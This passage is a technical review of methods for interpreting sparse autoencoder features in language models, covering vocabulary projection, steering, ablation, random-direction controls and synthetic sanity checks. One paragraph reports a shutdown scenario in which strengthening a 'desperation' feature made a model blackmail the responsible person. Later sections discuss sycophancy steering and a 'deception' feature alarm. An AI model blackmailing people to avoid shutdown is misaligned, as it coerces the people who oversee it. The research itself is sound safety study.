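The input score uses the same list. For each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, the researchers take the token with the highest activation:

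S_in = (these tokens that are also on the list) / (all these tokens)

The feature whose list consists of forms of "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely score high on both, and in the middle layers they tend to score low on both.

About 60% of the features have an output score below 0.01, meaning that even a strong push hardly made any of the 20 listed tokens likely to come next. The list may therefore not describe a feature's effect on the output. But the test is narrow, because it uses one opening and looks only at the next token. A feature that promotes "war" after "trade" might do nothing after "In my experience,".

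The few features that scored high on both had a different problem. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but raising it made the model write "lenses" over and over. Another has "missions" at the top, but raising it made the model write "statement". "Lenses" and "statement" are on those lists, but lower down. The top of the list seems to show what the feature responds to, while raising the feature makes the model write words that often come after that.

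Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, the average rating (out of 2) for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. A projected list is therefore much more useful when paired with a quick test of whether its tokens appear.

### Two features for "green"

Two features can have similar examples and similar projected tokens but different effects. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked one of Anthropic's models what colour grass is. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of several layers instead of copying one activation vector. Two features in nearby middle layers were active on the same token of the question. Both had top-activating examples about green in computer code and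 projected tokens related to green.

When the researchers inhibited one of them, feature B, the answer changed from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting feature A changed nothing.

To find how features A and B differ, they looked at which later features each one affects. They calculated these connections from the weights, counting pairs of features more heavily if they are often active together. Feature A mainly connects to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in web pages. Feature B connects to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green". This suggested that A should matter when the model is asked for the hex value of green. The model normally output 00FF00, but with A inhibited it output 0000FF, which is blue.

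Goel and colleagues then assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, inhibiting one feature changed the answer to a given prompt and inhibiting the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the one whose inhibition changed the answer. If that feature is ranked *k* out of *n*, the score is (*k* − 1) / (*n* − 1), so 0 is perfect and random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

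| Information about each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and projected tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus ranked little better than chance with examples alone, and adding the projected tokens barely helped. Downstream features helped more, but the ranking was still far from reliable. Anthropic presents this as preliminary work, to be treated like informal remarks at a lab meeting. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers chose features that were hard to tell apart by their examples and tokens. The test therefore shows that projection can fail to separate similar features, but not how useful it is for features in general.

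The same method can be used in safety testing. Researchers tested several features that appeared to be about desperation in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Only one feature had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than just discussing it, and it was the only one that made the model blackmail the person when the researchers strengthened it. However, someone has to interpret the downstream features too, and mislabeling one could mislead readers about the feature that feeds into it.

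### When a layer uses different coordinates

Projection assumes that the feature's layer uses the same coordinates as the output matrix. Zhang and colleagues consider this assumption the method's main limitation. In the toy example, the direction (1, 7) promotes "hair". Suppose an earlier layer stores the two numbers in the opposite order and a later layer swaps them back. In the earlier layer, the same feature has the direction (7, 1), and projecting it gives "tax" 2.6, "hair" 1.8, "the" 1.4 and "comb" −1.0. "Tax" ranks first, although the feature promotes "hair" once the numbers are swapped back.

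Projecting onto the vocabulary may miss information that a real network holds. In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026), a study of why language models miscount, a simple probe recovered the count from averaged activations almost perfectly, while the logit lens gave the right number at most 23.4% of the time on the same activations. The probe's directions were nearly perpendicular to the output matrix's rows for the number tokens.

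Projection also omits a feature's effects through later components, and the direct effect it shows may be a side effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that this produces "illusory" interpretations. If a component works mainly through a later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, the researcher should multiply the component's output by that head's matrices before using the output matrix. Other components mainly influence which positions a head attends to, and a list of promoted tokens would not show this.

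In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied directions that change a model's behaviour even though their projections look like noise. These directions were function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed each one by averaging the activations at the last token of prompts with worked examples of the task, then subtracting the average for prompts without examples. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

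Function vectors for the past tense, plurals and translation into Spanish steered models with over 90% accuracy. Yet their top 50 projected tokens included fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "oman", and at most 3.5% of the tokens, averaged across tasks, matched any correct answer. Nadaf concludes that these vectors encode an instruction to perform an operation rather than the answer. This makes sense because the vector for plurals has to work for every noun, so it has no single word to promote. An unreadable list is therefore poor evidence that a feature does nothing. But function vectors are not SAE features, and the study doesn't show how many SAE features behave like them.

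He also used the logit lens on the model's activations and found that it often missed answers that steering could produce. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy. Without steering, the right token was among the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. Steering worked where the lens failed in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model.

Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. In the last layer, the logit lens is essentially the model's own prediction, so it should show the answers that a successfully steered model gives. But even after steering, its best result for capitals was 7.8%. The steering score counts an answer anywhere in up to five generated tokens, whereas the lens score counts it only as the next token. The finding that the vectors' own projections are unreadable doesn't depend on this comparison.

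Nadaf considered whether different coordinates could explain the failures. The usual remedy is the tuned lens, which *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes as a learned translation from each layer to the output matrix:

w = W × norm(A h + b)

Here *h* is the activation vector, and training sets the matrix *A* and the offset *b* for each layer. Nadaf used a restricted version that can stretch and shift each coordinate but can't mix them. It closed only one of 14 gaps (the paper's main comparison counts 10), and the function vectors' projections remained unreadable. However, this version couldn't undo even the swap in the toy example, so the result doesn't rule out a difference in coordinates. A small neural network trained to find the answers succeeded in 5 of the 10 cases, which shows that in those cases the information was present in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

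*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the ordinary logit lens strongly predicts how well steering works. Nadaf's results give this little support, because steering worked in 58 of the 61 combinations where the lens could read the answer and in 10 of the 11 where it couldn't. The results may differ because the two studies use different vectors and measures. For a single feature, raising its activation and looking at the output is safer than relying on either general finding.

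### Reading more of the weights

A partial remedy is to multiply the feature by other matrices in the model as well. Liu and Deng do this without running any text. Besides the decoder direction, they use the encoder direction, the column of the SAE's first matrix that determines when the feature activates. They calculate four things for each feature:

- The encoder direction times the input matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, shows which tokens should activate the feature.
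- The decoder direction times the output matrix is the ordinary vocabulary projection.
- The decoder direction times the next layer's query matrices shows how the feature changes what a position in the text looks for.
- The decoder direction times the next layer's key matrices shows how it changes which other positions look at it.

The first of these helps to explain the "primary" feature. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, so a feature in an early layer can have a readable projection because it responds to a token, even if it doesn't make the model more likely to predict that token. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices. In its first layers, many features have a coherent list of input tokens, but almost none have a coherent list of output tokens. By the last layer, over half have a coherent output list and almost none have a coherent input list.

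To decide whether a list is coherent, Liu and Deng check whether its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether a few tokens have much higher scores than the rest. About a quarter of Gemma's features pass on average. For Gemma 2 9B, the fraction falls from 50% with the loosest cutoffs they tried to 10% with the strictest. Llama 3 70B, which was given only the tokens, matched their classification about 91% of the time. They tested it only on features that had passed all three checks or failed all three, so that figure excludes borderline features.

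They then tested the coherent lists by ablation, using passages that strongly activated each feature. Removing a feature changed the logit of its top projected token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing another feature of similar size, active at the same place but without a coherent list, changed that logit by at most 0.13. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the token was chosen from the first feature's list, so there was no reason to expect the second feature to affect it. But removing the first feature also changed the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary far more than removing the second did. These tests measure only the size of the logit change, not its direction, so they don't confirm that each feature promotes its top token.

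The attention calculations identify features that a token list would miss. When the researchers removed features they expected to direct attention, the relevant head's attention pattern typically changed about 100 times as much as when they removed matched features. The calculations cover only the next layer, so they would miss a feature that affects a head several layers later. They also normalise each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the sum of all active features.

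For transcoders, the WeightLens method in *Circuit Insights* (2025) likewise interprets features from the weights without a dataset or an explainer model. It doesn't apply directly to SAEs and does poorly on features that depend on context. A feature's role in attention is also harder to describe than a list of tokens. The calculation may show that a feature makes a position attend to positions where features 310 and 4,022 are active, but a person needs reliable labels for those two features to interpret the result.

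## Changing a feature and observing the output

The weights give only indirect evidence of what a feature does to the output. To measure the effect, a researcher changes the feature while the subject model runs and compares the output with that of an unchanged run. This tests the output claim and, under stricter conditions, the use claim.

### Steering, clamping and ablation

Steering adds the feature's direction to the activation vector:

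h′ = h + c × d / ‖d‖

Here *h* is the activation vector at one token and *d* is the feature's decoder direction. Dividing *d* by its length ‖d‖ gives it a length of 1, so the strength *c* alone sets how far *h* moves. A negative *c* moves *h* in the opposite direction. Researchers often add the same amount at every token, including those in the prompt.

Clamping holds the feature at a chosen value *v*. If the feature's activation at a token is *f*, the researcher adds (v − f) × d. Ablation is clamping at zero, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution, f × d. Mean ablation clamps the feature at its average activation. To remove several features at once, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the sum of their contributions.

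These methods can have different effects on the same text. Suppose *d* has length 1 and the feature's activation is 3 at one token and 0 at the next. Steering with *c* = 5 adds 5 at both tokens. Clamping at 5 adds 2 at the first and 5 at the second. Ablation subtracts 3 at the first and changes nothing at the second. Steering with *c* = −5 subtracts 5 at both, which goes further than removing the feature, because an SAE feature's activation never falls below zero.

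### Setting up the test

A careful steering test has six steps:

1. Write down what the label predicts, including which answers or words to count.
2. Choose some prompts on the labelled topic and some unrelated ones, such as a request for a recipe.
3. Choose several strengths in both directions, scaled to the size of the activations.
4. Generate several outputs for each prompt and strength, including a strength of zero.
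5. Repeat this with random directions that distort the activations by the same amount.
6. Count the predicted answers or words, and check that the text still makes sense.

The strengths have to suit the model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the activation vectors in three small chat models. It was 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma 2 2B and 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, so they used strengths of up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. A strength of 10 is large for Llama but would hardly affect Qwen.

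Steering strength can also be measured in multiples of the feature's peak activation. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered features of Gemma 3 4B at plus and minus twice the peak. Much higher strengths change the kind of response as well as its size. Guo and colleagues used gradients to predict the effect of steering. They predicted the direction correctly for nearly all features when steering at the peak, but at five times the peak, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size.

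Steering a feature in both directions can reveal effects that one direction would miss. Danilov and colleagues found features that make prose more vivid when raised and make a role-playing model talk like an AI assistant again when lowered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict which direction would show the effect they were looking for, and were right for only one of their three models.

Random directions are needed as a comparison because almost any strong push changes the output. Danilov and colleagues tried 50 random directions in each of three layers, at strengths similar to those of the real features. A feature counted as having a stable effect if a language model found the effect in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups of prompts. Between 40% and 72% of the random directions also met this standard. But most of their effects were inconsistent across groups, and none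 of them brought back the assistant as some real features did. A visible effect is therefore weak evidence for a label unless the label predicts that effect.

Two directions distort an activation equally if they change its length and its angle by the same amount. For an added vector that is perpendicular to *h*,

‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 + (c / ‖h‖)²)

and the cosine between *h* and *h′* is one divided by this ratio. In Qwen, the activation vectors have an average length of about 840 while the model is writing its answer. A strength of 1,000 then gives a ratio of 1.55 and a cosine of 0.64, close to the 1.57 and 0.64 that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured on the prompts. The added vector is longer than the activation itself.

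### Reading the result without a judge

A changed answer is the easiest result to interpret. If the model has to choose between "True" and "False", a program can count how many answers change.

Probabilities can show smaller effects. Gemma 2 9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues removed two features that a statistical method had linked to such answers. Removing the top-ranked one hardly changed the probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd changed the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been lowering it. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

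A program can also compare the logits of the whole vocabulary before and after steering. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, did this for 300 features in each of four models. The contexts included ones that strongly activate the feature, random ones, and ones where it is mostly inactive. One of his measures is stability:

stability = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)

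where Δᵢ is the list of logit changes in context *i* and Δ̄ is the average list. A value near 1 means that steering raises and lowers the same tokens everywhere. A low value is a warning that a label based on a few steered outputs may not fit other contexts. Duan also counted how many features in a later layer moved, relative to the size of the effect on the logits. Neither measure needs a judge or even any generated text. But they show only how consistent and contained an effect is, and someone still has to check whether it matches the label.

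For longer outputs, a program can count words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen searched for ten patterns such as "as an AI" to find disclaimers, and counted "we" and "I" to detect a change of voice. Anyone can inspect and rerun such a rule, but it finds only what its author thought of. For example, a list of words about Spain would probably miss the code comment in Spanish that Jørgensen and Hansen got from their "spain" feature.

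For an effect such as "more theatrical", there may be no usable word list. People can then judge a sample of outputs themselves, or use their labels for the sample to check a language model's judgments. Danilov and colleagues had two people label 191 steered outputs without seeing the model's judgments, and the two agreed on 93% of them. The model found 98% of the effects the first person had marked, and that person had marked 90% of the effects the model reported.

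### Why ablation can understate a feature's role

Removing one feature may change nothing if other features carry the same information. Danilov and colleagues chose to steer because, in a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they knew it was connected with. An SAE may have split one concept among several features, and the model can also read the same information at another token.

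Removing several components together can reveal components whose roles are otherwise hidden. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes the components that seem to matter most, then looks for others that have become important in their absence. It finds that some components with little effect in the intact model are backups.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe another way ablation can mislead. They studied four chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the preference for the correct answer. Other neurons in later layers worked against the correct answer, even before any ablation. When the researchers weakened the main neurons, this opposition weakened too.

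Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main neuron adds 4 points to the correct answer's lead and a later neuron that reacts to it subtracts 1. Removing the main neuron takes away its 4 points but also stops the later neuron from subtracting 1, so the lead drops by only 3. The later neuron has merely stopped subtracting, although it looks as if it is compensating for the removal.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues changed the main neurons gradually. They wrote the strength of the signal as λ, which is 1 for the normal activation, −1 for the activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 for the midpoint. Within this range, a later neuron's contribution to the correct answer was close to a straight line:

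contribution = a + γλ

where *a* and γ are constants for that neuron. If the neuron only stepped in once the signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ clearly different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative, meaning that they pushed against the main signal.

The same scale shows that setting an activation to zero doesn't always remove only the information of interest. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on the true version of a statement and 4 on the false version, so the neutral midpoint is 7. Setting the activation to 0 gives λ = −2.3, far beyond the false version's λ = −1. An SAE feature is often inactive on the other version, so its values might be 10 and 0. Setting it to 0 then gives λ = −1, which is the same as substituting its value from the other version. Ahmad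 and colleagues tested directions taken from the model's weights, not SAE features, so it is unknown how often SAE features have such opponents.

If removing a feature doesn't change the output, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. Damage from removing a feature can be strong evidence that the model does use it, if removing equally active features does less damage. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports such a result, with accuracy falling in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type when the selected features were removed.

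### Why steering can overstate it

Steering still works when other features carry the same information, because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies. But it can put the model in a state it never reaches on its own, and the change in output may come from that state rather than from what the feature normally does.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering with the change in activations that correct examples produce naturally. The models saw ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish, with the answers shuffled, so "dog" might be paired with "gato" (cat). Adding a function vector, computed from prompts with correct examples, made the models favour the right answer again. For comparison, the researchers replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the prompt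 with correct examples, in the chosen layer and every later one.

| | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect of steering, relative to the reference | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking the vector to natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Steering at natural size had almost no effect. Neither did copying the real activation from the correct prompt into the chosen layer alone, so the information may reach the answer through other tokens or layers. When steering did work, it apparently wasn't because it recreated the natural state at that point.

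Shih and colleagues also tried other vectors of the same length. In Llama, these had little effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked at least as well as the one made for the tested task, while a random vector had about a third of its effect. The study covers only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there, and function vectors are not SAE features. But it shows why a researcher should compare *c* with the feature's natural activations before concluding that the model uses the feature in this way.

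An edit in the same study passed a stricter test. The researchers trained a model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. They then changed the model's internal record of its position without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random edits. When the next move was different, the answer changed accordingly, which couldn't happen if the edit simply pushed the model towards one answer.

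### Anthropic's study of 29 features

The problem of strength was already clear in Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). Anthropic had previously checked its labels by steering a few features and reading the results. Raising the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, for example, made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. The 2024 paper tested 29 features related to social bias and politics on multiple-choice questions.

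The researchers tried steering factors from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on tests of general and medical knowledge remained reasonably stable for all 29 features when the factor was between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside this range.

*Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example of steering a feature labelled "gender bias awareness". The model had to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it chose "she" and added a comment about nursing as a mostly female profession. At 12, it wrote about men in primary school teaching instead of completing the sentence. A program that scored the outputs by counting words about gender might rate this one highest.

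Even within the usable range, the text that activates a feature didn't always predict what steering would do. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's measured gender bias by 10%, but also increased age bias by 13%. A feature about opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

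Some of these side effects may come from the model's associations between opinions rather than from bad labels. When the researchers used ordinary prompts to give the model a view on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers also varied, from 16% to 51%. The measurements were noisy, with ten samples per question, and the 29 features are a tiny fraction of the millions in that SAE.

### A disclaimer feature at five strengths

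Researchers typically check a label by steering one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen treat this as one cell of a grid. The grid combines each choice of what to steer (a single feature, several features together or a random direction) with each strength.

One of their Qwen features was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on answers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked Qwen eight questions about itself, such as whether it is sentient, and collected 12 answers per question at each steering strength. Diversity in the table is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, relative to unsteered answers. The last row gives the answers that a standard detector flagged as broken.

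| Strength | −1,000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Diversity | 0.58 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Flagged as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Raising the feature made disclaimers much rarer. If the label described the feature's effect, they should have become more common, or at least stayed as common. At +500, Qwen's answers were often contemplative, and one described Qwen as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Lowering the feature also reduced disclaimers, so someone who had tested only negative strengths would have accepted the label.

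However, most of the contemplative answers soon began to repeat themselves. Only 12 of the 96 were intact, meaning they repeated no five-word sequence and used enough different words. Without steering, 89 of 96 were intact.

A similar feature in Gemma gave a cleaner result at a negative strength. At −200, all 36 answers were written in a "we" voice, compared with 5.6% without steering. Diversity was 0.98, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The share with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, so most answers had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer. From the feature's label, we would expect fewer disclaimers at a negative strength, but not the switch to "we".

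The original Qwen label may have been poor. When the researchers gave some of the feature's top-activating answers to Claude Opus 4.7, it described them as introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. That label fits the contemplative voice much better. The examples came from the study's own prompts rather than a broad corpus, so a larger sample might have led to a better label from the start.

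Two other Qwen features help distinguish a change of voice from a breakdown. Strengthening a feature about humans creating art made philosophical words steadily more common up to +500, where they appeared in 98.6% of outputs. With a feature about metaphysical questions, the share fell from about half to 1.4% at +1,000. This drop was due to a breakdown rather than a reversal of the feature's effect, since 88.9% of the outputs at that strength were loops or nonsense.

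The researchers then tested 50 Qwen features with a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one possible change of voice, which turned out to be repeated fragments. This doesn't show that such changes are rare, because the strengths that altered Qwen's voice usually also damaged its text. The rule also missed the disclaimer feature, so the number of labels that fail in this way is unknown.

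### Three features suppressed together

The same study tested three Qwen features connected with philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at −500 did not impair the model's performance on unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three at −500 made it write recipes with the usual layout and meaningless content. One was headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and had codes in place of quantities.

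A program searched the outputs for such codes. The comparisons used vectors that distorted the activations about equally:

| What was steered | Outputs with codes | Flagged as broken | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three features, −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1,000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions, −1,000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five other groups of three features, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3 to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

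The codes are a particular kind of damage. The random directions also did damage, making outputs less varied and triggering the standard detector more often than the three features did, but they almost never removed a recipe's content while keeping its form. Three of the six flagged outputs from the random directions were false alarms such as "fiscal year (FY)", so the true difference is probably larger. However, all 72 outputs came from six prompts, and four of the seven flagged ones were soup recipes.

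The evidence that the features do damage only in combination is weaker. The three feature vectors are nearly perpendicular and add up to a longer one, so suppressing all three at −500 is about as strong an intervention as suppressing one at −955. Suppressing all three caused damage in 7 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 90 for one feature at −1,000, and the margins of error overlap slightly. In Llama, suppressing a single feature at matched strength broke 12.5% of the outputs on unrelated tasks, compared with 20.8% for three features and none for random directions. Much of the extra damage from suppressing three features in Llama may therefore come from the stronger intervention.

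In Gemma, the damage appeared when the researchers raised the features. Raising three together broke 58.3% of the outputs on unrelated tasks, while random directions of matched strength broke 1.7%. The direction clearly matters in all three models, but the evidence that the features have a special joint role is strongest in Qwen.

### Degraded text that detectors miss

Steering studies often use a program to discard broken text. The standard detector in the grid study flagged an output if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated a word six times in a row, or repeated a character 21 times in a row. It missed text that kept repeating longer phrases. When the researchers raised the three Qwen features together at +500, the detector flagged none of the outputs on unrelated tasks, even though their diversity was 0.35 and none were intact.

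Another common check measures surprise, or how hard the text is for the unsteered model to predict. This can favour the wrong outputs, because repetitive text is easier to predict than text in a new voice. Surprise was 6.8 times the normal level for the contemplative answers. For another feature, which produced strings like ", I, as, have, no, personal, feelings", it was 1.3 times normal, low enough to pass.

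Counting distinct words is a simple improvement. The comparison should use unsteered answers to the same prompts, since a recipe repeats more words than an essay. But this count can't show that a text makes sense, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose their cutoff for intact text by inspection, without human ratings. It is still worth having a person read a random sample at each steering strength.

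### When the effect follows the answer letter

In a multiple-choice test, a steering vector may push the model towards a letter rather than the answer it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with questions about whether behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built steering vectors from pairs of prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors.

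Suppose the researchers built a vector to make the model choose "expected", which was option C at the time. In the new test, A is "expected", B is "taboo" and C is "normal". The vector should now move the model towards A if it controls the meaning, or still towards C if it controls the letter.

Averaged over four models and three kinds of vector, the effect depended more on the letter than on the meaning. The score is the change in the model's log-probability for the target answer relative to the alternative, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The score was 4.63 with the original letters. With the letters reassigned as in the example, it was 3.00 towards the original letters and −0.33 towards the intended meaning. The letter had the larger effect in all five reassignments, although the meaning had an effect of 2.18 in one of them.

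However, in a larger test that also varied the order of the options and the symbols, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter. The overall effect also followed the meaning in all five reassignments on another dataset, which asked whether actions were bad, ok or good. Shih and colleagues found that part of their steering effect stayed with the same label after they changed what the label stood for.

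The researchers normally built the vector from the activation just before the answer, after the model had read the options. When they instead used the activation at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the letters nearly vanished.

These vectors are not SAE features, and a feature found in ordinary text seems less likely to be tied to an answer letter. But researchers could make the same mistake if they choose features because those features separate the answers to multiple-choice questions. They can check by keeping the feature and strength fixed while reassigning the answer letters, and by repeating the test with X, Y and Z or whole words in place of the original letters.

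Open-ended answers can lead to a different conclusion than multiple-choice ones. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice answers but didn't increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector increased sycophancy in free text but not in the multiple-choice scores. Language models rated the free text, and their ratings agreed closely with people's on a sample of 180 answers.

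### What a successful test supports

Suppose raising a feature labelled "hair" makes the model write coherently about hair, even when someone asks for a recipe, and adding random directions of matched strength doesn't. This is good evidence for the output claim at the strengths and on the kinds of prompt the researcher tried. Other prompts may give a different result. For example, one of the two "green" features mattered for naming the colour of grass, and the other for giving the colour's hex code.

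Steering alone is much weaker evidence that the model uses the feature, because it can create an effect that the feature doesn't have at its natural strength. A better test is to ablate the feature on questions about hair where it is already active. If the answers get worse, but ablating equally active features doesn't make them worse, the model relies on the feature for those questions. An interchange intervention is an even stricter test.

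Neither method provides much evidence about the input claim. Steering activates the feature by hand, skipping the step in which text would normally activate it. The "hair" feature could pass the steering test and still activate on passages about tax law. Ablation provides slightly more evidence. Removing an inactive feature changes nothing, so a changed answer shows that the feature was active somewhere in that prompt. But a researcher can read this directly from the activation map, which also shows the prompts where the feature is active without affecting the answer. If an alarm goes off whenever a "deception" feature is active, researchers therefore still need to check when the feature activates, even if steering succeeds.

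## Running the same tests on random and known features

Steering a model with a random direction often changes its output, so a visible effect doesn't confirm a feature's label. Passing other tests also means little if meaningless features pass just as often. Researchers can estimate how often that happens by running the same test on random features. They can also run it on features whose meaning they already know to measure how often correct labels pass.

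### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule combines these two pass rates with the researcher's belief before the test:

belief after a pass = (p × g) / (p × g + (1 − p) × b)

Here *p* is the researcher's belief, before the test, that the label is good, *g* is the share of good labels that pass, and *b* is the share of bad labels that pass. In an invented example, the researcher thinks the label is equally likely to be good or bad, and 90% of good labels pass. If 30% of bad labels also pass, a pass raises the belief from 50% to 75%. If 87% of bad labels pass, a pass raises it only to 51%. A failure would lower it to 13% in the first case and 43% in the second.

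Passing a second test with rates of 90% and 30% would raise the belief from 75% to 90%, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Detection and fuzzing errors probably aren't independent when both tests use the same scorer and excerpts.

### Known features in synthetic data

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activation vectors from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these vectors, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so a perfect match was possible. They measured the cosine between each true feature and the nearest decoder direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

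When all the features were equally common, three of the designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no true features. BatchTopK had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9% of them.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about 6% of the vectors and the rarest in about three per million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all common. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all activations, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features. Uneven frequencies can't explain the failures in the version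 where all features were equally common. There, the SAEs must have found other directions that also combine to reconstruct the vectors fairly well.

Unlike real features, these artificial ones are independent of each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use a larger test with 16,384 features, most arranged in hierarchies, so that a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. None of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly either. Matryoshka did best in their experiments but worst when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same data. The two groups used different training settings and measures of recovery, and it is unclear which difference caused the disagreement.

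Known features can also expose a faulty test. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect SAE from the true features and scored it on a common benchmark that measures how well removing features corrects a biased classifier. Eleven of 35 imperfect SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. This setup can't test autointerp, because its vectors don't come from text.

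### SAEs with frozen random parts

Real models don't come with a list of true features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that could learn only in part:

- In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions are random and never change. The encoder still learns when to activate each feature.
- In the frozen-encoder SAE, the directions that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
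- In the soft-frozen SAE, the decoder directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The encoder learns freely.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best feature for a concept. Guessing would give 0.5.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
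|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact without altering others. For example, researchers replace some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

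In the autointerp test, GPT-4o mini labelled 200 features from each SAE and then judged 50 activating and 50 non-activating passages per feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one (0.88 in the paper's main text). These averages are not the shares of features that pass, so they can't be used as *g* and *b* in the formula above.

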